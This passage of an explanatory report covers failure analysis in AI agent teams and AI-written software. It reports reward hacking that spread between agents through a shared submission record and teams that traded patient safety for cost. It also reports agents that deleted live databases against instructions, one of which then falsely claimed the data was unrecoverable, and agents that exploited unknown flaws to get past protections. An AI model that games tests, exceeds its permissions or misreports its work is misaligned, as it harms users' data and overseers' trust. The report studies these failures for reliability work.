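The safety and cost goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and the budget allowed the program to treat only 14 (14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000). Catching 27 cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts for eight programmers, who could not message one another. All the agents in a team used the same Anthropic model,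 and the researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender and had to weigh misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave on a task from the model's behaviour alone, or from a team's behaviour on another task.

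To explain the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams that used Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. A programming agent told to write one module tended to stay within it. Owners usually want this, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also do harm.

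The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap. The table shows each method's average gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The last column compares only runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing.

| Set-up | Gain | Gain among runs with similar behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
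| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, but was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Most of the benefit of having a safety lead disappears in the last column, which suggests that the role helped because someone then tested and repaired the complete program. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems instead to have made each programmer more cautious in its own part.

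Several obvious remedies did not reliably help. Having agents review one another's code made little difference, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not help enough either, perhaps because sharing responsibility equally is close to the original problem. A lead agent was also the remedy that helped in the experiment with a shared computing budget described earlier.

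The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Runs in which an agent fixed a problem may also have differed from the others in other ways. The success of the safety lead is stronger evidence, because in that case the researchers changed the suspected cause directly. In the news task, however, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

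The researchers also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, but with most of the other models, the team and single-agent scores already differed little. All the models came from Anthropic, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other companies' models.

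Failure attribution involves finding a step to correct, which would be difficult with the sepsis program because the problem was a final test that nobody ran. An investigator could blame the manager for not assigning the test, or any of the eight programmers for not running it anyway.

### How cheating spreads

An agent can also learn bad behaviour from another agent's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. Some agents instead cheated, against their instructions, by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

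Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so they had nobody to copy.

Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The sentence was true and probably looked harmless, but 30 of 68 single agents cheated when they received it, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

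When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. This is probably because the record shows agents a method that works and the label suggests that the method is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same code and changed only the label. Agents copied the cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted", but most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected", so both the permission and the method mattered.

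This makes it hard to stop the spread by catching cheats:

- A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.
- An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well.
- A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. With one cheat in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.
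- The same kind of warning did much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

The habit could also carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over in a new conversation with only the first agent's notes, where the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

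Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of neighbours, since a problem that leads agents to cheat would also give them more cheating neighbours. The experiments that changed only the record don't have this weakness. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

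One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often such outbreaks begin in real use.

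If one of these teams delivered bad code, the usual definition of a decisive error might identify the first agent that cheated as the cause. But correcting that agent's step would not have prevented the failure if another agent was about to cheat for the same reason. The faulty test, the sentence about acceptance and the automatic label all contributed, and none of them is a step an agent took. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, which would change the system rather than any agent.

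### How much the transcripts help

A team of AI agents can leave investigators a fuller record than ordinary software or a human team usually does. Agents communicate in messages and files, mostly in plain language, and a system can easily store every message and command. Ordinary software records only what somebody decided to log, and people in human teams settle many things in conversations that nobody writes down. With a record of the agents' work, Srinivasan and colleagues could check whether any of nine agents had ever run the complete program. Researchers can also rerun a team with one thing changed, as Vaid did with the labels.

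Faults can be hard to find even in a complete transcript. *MASIF* (2026) used a language model to look for implicit failures, faults that a run does not openly signal, in 1,828 traces. Two people then checked 45 of those traces and found 21 further faults in 11 of them, but only five of the 21 were found by both. Identifying the missed or disputed faults often required evidence from distant parts of the transcript. The refund example has only six steps, but in a larger task the same misreading could occur a hundred steps before the wrong answer.

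Some of the evidence may also be missing. A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. If the agents have different owners and keep private records, as in the teams that *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies, an investigator may get only one side of the exchange. In the refund example, the researcher's transcript would show the mistake only if the system had stored the file the researcher opened, including the note about dollars, as well as the message it sent.

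Readable transcripts probably make agent teams easier to investigate than human teams of the same size, at least when one company controls all the records. Agent teams compare less well with ordinary software. If a conventional program had added up the refunds, an engineer could have found the line that read the file and ignored the currency. The error would also have recurred on every run, whereas the researcher agent might read the note correctly next time without any repair.

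## AI that writes, patches and runs other software

AI can make an outage harder to explain even when the system that failed contains no AI model. AI tools now write much of the new code and find security flaws that engineers have to fix. A payment program may follow the same kind of written rules as it did ten years ago, but it changes more often, and the people who approve each change may understand less of it.

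### What more changes do to a diagnosis

A patch is a change that fixes a fault in software, often a security flaw. Suppose that one patch in 1,000 causes an outage (the figure is invented). A company that installs 170 patches a month then has a 16 per cent chance of at least one outage that month. If it installs 1,400, the chance is 75 per cent, although each patch is as safe as before. If hurried testing then doubles the risk of each patch, the chance rises to 94 per cent.

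*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. No customer needs all of these fixes, because they cover many products, but the increase gives an idea of the extra patching work.

Patches can also interfere with one another, as product features do. Eight times as many patches make 68 times as many pairs that could conflict.

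When a system fails, engineers usually ask first what changed just before. If only one thing changed, they can undo it and see whether the system recovers. If 30 changes went in that day, undoing them one at a time could take all night. Undoing them all at once may restore service, but it doesn't show which change caused the failure, and it reopens any security holes the changes had closed. AI can also help find the cause, since a model can read 30 changes in minutes and the best models are now fairly good at diagnosis.

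### The dispute over the November 2026 outages

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, the FAA, several banks, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency all had outages, and many people suspected that AI had caused them.

The most specific version of this suspicion concerns patches. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and the banks. The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress much the same. In this account, the banks and agencies had used AI models to search their own systems for flaws. They knew that attackers had similar models, so they installed a great many fixes at once, which temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

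The Washington Sun relied on three unnamed people, and Stanciuc notes that The Next Web had not verified the report. Warner's office may have learned of the patches in the same private talks, in which case the two accounts would not be independent. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, is stronger than this evidence supports.

The NSA said publicly only that its classified network had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Maintenance often includes patching, so the statement is compatible with Warner's claim but doesn't confirm it. One person told Matishak (2026, *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*) that the network had been unstable for weeks. Weeks of hurried patching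 could have caused that, or an older problem could have.

On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent glitches on real-time security patching prompted by AI (Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). This is better evidence about the banks because Moynihan spoke on the record and was in a position to know. The bank had disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, an Anthropic model. But a bank would rather talk about urgent security work than about its own mistake, and outsiders can't check the explanation without a technical report like Microsoft's.

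Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the monitoring company Honeycomb, thought AI had nothing to do with the outages. In Walker (2026), *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, she called them "cascading failures", a decades-old problem, and compared them to a broken traffic light that gradually blocks a whole district. She also said the incidents had very little in common. Her description clearly fits the Microsoft outage.

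Both explanations can be true of the same outage, though, because a cascade spreads a small fault, while a flood of patches would explain why there are more small faults to begin with. We can rule out a patch only if we know what triggered the cascade, and the public accounts differ a lot in how much detail they include about that.

| Outage | Cause given in public | Specific claim of a link to patches for AI-found flaws |
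|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A latent defect, exposed by maintenance and heavy traffic | None |
| FAA, 13 November | A new device on an old network, with the details in dispute | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | An internal software bug | From Warner's office |
| United Airlines, 16 November | A technology problem | None |
| Bank of America, same week | Security patching | From its chief executive |
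| NSA, 17 November | Routine maintenance | From Warner's office |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | None |

Patches for AI-found flaws therefore probably contributed to the trouble at Bank of America, and possibly to that at the NSA and JPMorgan Chase. They don't explain the two largest outages, at Microsoft and the FAA, well. Microsoft traced its defect to a July update, which can't have been part of a rush in November. Its planned maintenance might have included urgent patches, but that is speculation. The FAA's contractor was replacing old telephone lines.

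Government officials tended to treat the outages as a group. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher (2026), *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). On 18 November, security officials told a House committee that routine maintenance and patching had caused the disruptions (DiMolfetta (2026), *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). The officials were mainly trying to rule out a cyberattack, so they had little need to distinguish outages caused by a patch from those caused by a new router.

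Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin raised the possibility that AI systems that write and change code were also contributing. The public accounts don't show whether they were, because companies that report a software bug rarely say who or what wrote the faulty code.

It is also unclear whether November was unusual. Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But its analyst told Walker that there had been only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with the usual five. Both can be true because the number of reports depends on how many people each outage affects. By Deutscher's figure, Microsoft's outage alone cut off 450 million users from their email.

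If major outages happen independently and average five a month, 27 per cent of months will have three or fewer. If the average had doubled to ten, only 1 per cent would. The count is therefore good evidence that major outages had not doubled, but a smaller increase could easily go unnoticed, since with an average of six, 15 per cent of months would still have three or fewer. Downdetector also relies on public complaints, so it would miss outages on an internal network like the NSA's and probably many of the small faults that hurried patches cause.

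Patching more slowly would also be risky. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff can't fully test every update because attackers exploit known flaws so quickly. He compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He also hoped that the number of patches would peak and then fall as companies fixed the underlying problems. That seems plausible for old code, but the number of patches also depends on how many flaws new code contains.

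### How review changes when AI writes the code

The best measurements of this come from a single company. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

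The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer's output rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90 per cent of them. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as before, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

Automated reviewers filled most of the gap. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Together with the growth in volume, these percentages imply roughly the following numbers for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce:

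| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human or otherwise reviewed, without comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

So human reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number that no second person had looked at rose about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly. Developers didn't seem to need more bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality.

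For outages, the number of bad changes matters more than their share. If the share stays about the same while the volume triples, the company has to reverse nearly three times as many changes. The two-week window is also too short to catch latent defects. Microsoft's July update would have passed this test. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss incidents, and that the company may have used AI mainly for safer changes.

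The figures on incidents are weaker. Cortex, which sells software for managing engineering teams, reported in *Engineering in the Age of AI* (2026) that pull requests per author had risen by 20 per cent in a year and incidents per pull request by 23.5 per cent. Together, these increases mean about 48 per cent more incidents per author (1.2 × 1.235 ≈ 1.48). But the report compares one year with the next, not teams that use AI with teams that don't, and Cortex benefits if customers worry about the problem.

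The AI-written code may also be outside the old systems that officials blamed in November. When developers adopted AI at the company that He and colleagues studied, output per developer rose by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. If other companies are similar, AI has so far affected old systems more through the flaws it finds than through the code it writes.

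### How well people understand the code

An engineer investigating a failure will often ask whoever wrote a change what it was supposed to do. If an AI tool wrote the change, the person who submitted it may not know. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested part of this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software engineers to complete short tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, half with an AI assistant and half without. In a quiz straight afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code.

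Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who had it write the code. All of them were learning an unfamiliar tool, so experienced engineers who work in a system they know well may lose less.

Other research cited by He and colleagues is mixed. They use a 2026 study, *More Code, Less Understanding?*, as evidence that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership. But in a controlled experiment they also cite, developers had no more difficulty extending programs that others had written with AI than programs written without it.

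Software has always included code that nobody understands, usually because the people who wrote it left years ago. When AI writes the code, this can happen with code that is only a week old. A company can reduce the problem by keeping the developer's instructions to the tool, which show what the change was for. A model can also explain unfamiliar code on request, but somebody has to check the explanation.

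Lost records can be as serious as lost understanding. In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) describe a stock-trading system at their own firm. AI agents made most of the changes to its software, but a person assigned their tasks and approved what went live. The system did badly in spring 2026 and then recovered strongly.

Liu and Chen could not confirm the obvious explanation, that market conditions had become unfavorable to the system and then favorable again. The software had kept changing during the bad months, and nobody had recorded which version produced each recommendation. In March, for example, the system changed how it looked up its trained models. If the firm had a losing recommendation from that month but no record of which lookup method produced it, the evidence would be consistent with either method. Even a complete record would only identify the version used, not show whether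 the other one would have avoided the loss.

In June, a language model reviewing the system's results suggested changing a setting that had no effect in the mode the system was using. The firm did not change it. If it had, the later recovery could easily have looked like proof that the change worked.

Liu and Chen point out that conventional machine learning systems have the same record-keeping problem, and they don't compare their system with one that people built. Agents probably make the problem more common because they make frequent changes so easy. An ordinary remedy is to have the program automatically store its version with every output.

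### Agents that act on live systems

AI agents have also caused outages directly. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible, and announced that the company would separate live databases from development databases.

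The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes the previous December. According to the newspaper, the agent decided to delete and recreate its working environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the interruption had affected only a cost-tracking service in one region. It attributed the interruption to user error, because someone had misconfigured the access permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

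If both accounts are accurate, the outage would not have happened without both the permissions and the agent's decision. Amazon named the permissions as the cause, which were easier for it to fix and don't reflect badly on a product it sells.

The most detailed account is *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) by Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online school for data engineers. He describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a record, called the state file, of what already exists.

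1. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore behaved as if nothing existed and began to create duplicates.
2. He stopped it and asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old files to the new computer.
3. The agent put the old state file in place. Terraform's record now described the school's live system.
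4. The agent suggested that it would be cleaner to have Terraform delete everything than to remove the duplicates one by one. This sounded reasonable to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead.
5. Terraform deleted the live system, including the database and its automatic backups.

AWS found another copy of the data and restored it about a day later. Grigorev mainly blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and now checks and runs destructive commands himself.

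This was a familiar kind of interaction failure. Terraform correctly deleted what its record listed, and the agent's suggestion would have been fine if the record had listed only the duplicates. A tired engineer could have made the same mistake. The agent probably made the mistake more likely, because Grigorev was approving steps he would otherwise have had to work out himself.

None of these three outages was hard to explain. Each involved one agent and a destructive action, and in Grigorev's case the agent had written down its reason just before it acted. An outage could be harder to explain in a large system where an agent takes many small actions while something else is already going wrong.

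### Agents as first responders

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to deal with failures at any hour. Boris Tane argued in *On-Call is Now Theatre* (2026) that AI agents can already do most of this work. He wants agents to receive every alarm, investigate it and fix what they can. They would call a person only for new kinds of problems, and would hand over the evidence they collected. Tane has started a company based on this idea, though he expects most teams won't adopt it.

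There is a good case for having an AI agent respond to alarms. Many alarms have routine causes, and people work badly when they have just been woken up. An agent can also start within seconds, while an engineer may need ten minutes to find a laptop and log in. A quick repair can keep retries from turning a small fault into a lasting overload.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects that putting AI agents on call will work in many cases and then fail badly in one. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) treats an on-call agent as a control system. A controller must be more complex to handle more situations, so only something as complex as an AI agent could deal with incidents in general. But the behaviour of a more complex controller is harder for people to predict. Hochstein thinks unexpected behaviour by control systems contributes to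 the worst failures, and gives the 737 MAX as an example.

Hochstein also thinks that agents are unpredictable in a way that human colleagues are not. His evidence is an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As he describes the incidents, the agents pursued their goals by means a human would not have chosen, such as using previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections.

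Tane assumes that an agent that can't solve a problem will call a person. Hochstein worries that it will first try several fixes and make things worse. The engineers who then join would have to understand both the original fault, already too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has done since. They may even have to fight agents that keep trying to help. Hochstein presents this as a prediction and cites no outage in which it has happened.

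Older automation has also acted in ways engineers did not intend. During the Amazon outage of October 2025, a load balancer kept removing healthy machines until engineers turned off its automatic failover. The load balancer followed a written rule, so once engineers recognised the rule, they could predict what it would do next. An AI agent may try something different each time, but unlike the load balancer, it leaves a record of its commands and often its reasons.

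Mistakes in diagnosis will also be more serious if the agent acts on them. The best model in the tests described earlier was wrong about one time in eight. At that rate, an agent that handled 200 incidents a year and always acted on its first answer would act on the wrong component about 25 times. Usually this would only waste a few minutes, but it could do damage if the agent deleted data or moved all traffic elsewhere.

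Companies could let agents investigate everything but take only actions that are easy to reverse, and make them stop and call a person after two failed attempts. This would prevent much of what Hochstein fears, but it is hard to tell which actions are safe. Even restarting a program, which looks like the most harmless action, can destroy evidence, and in the Microsoft outage waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted.
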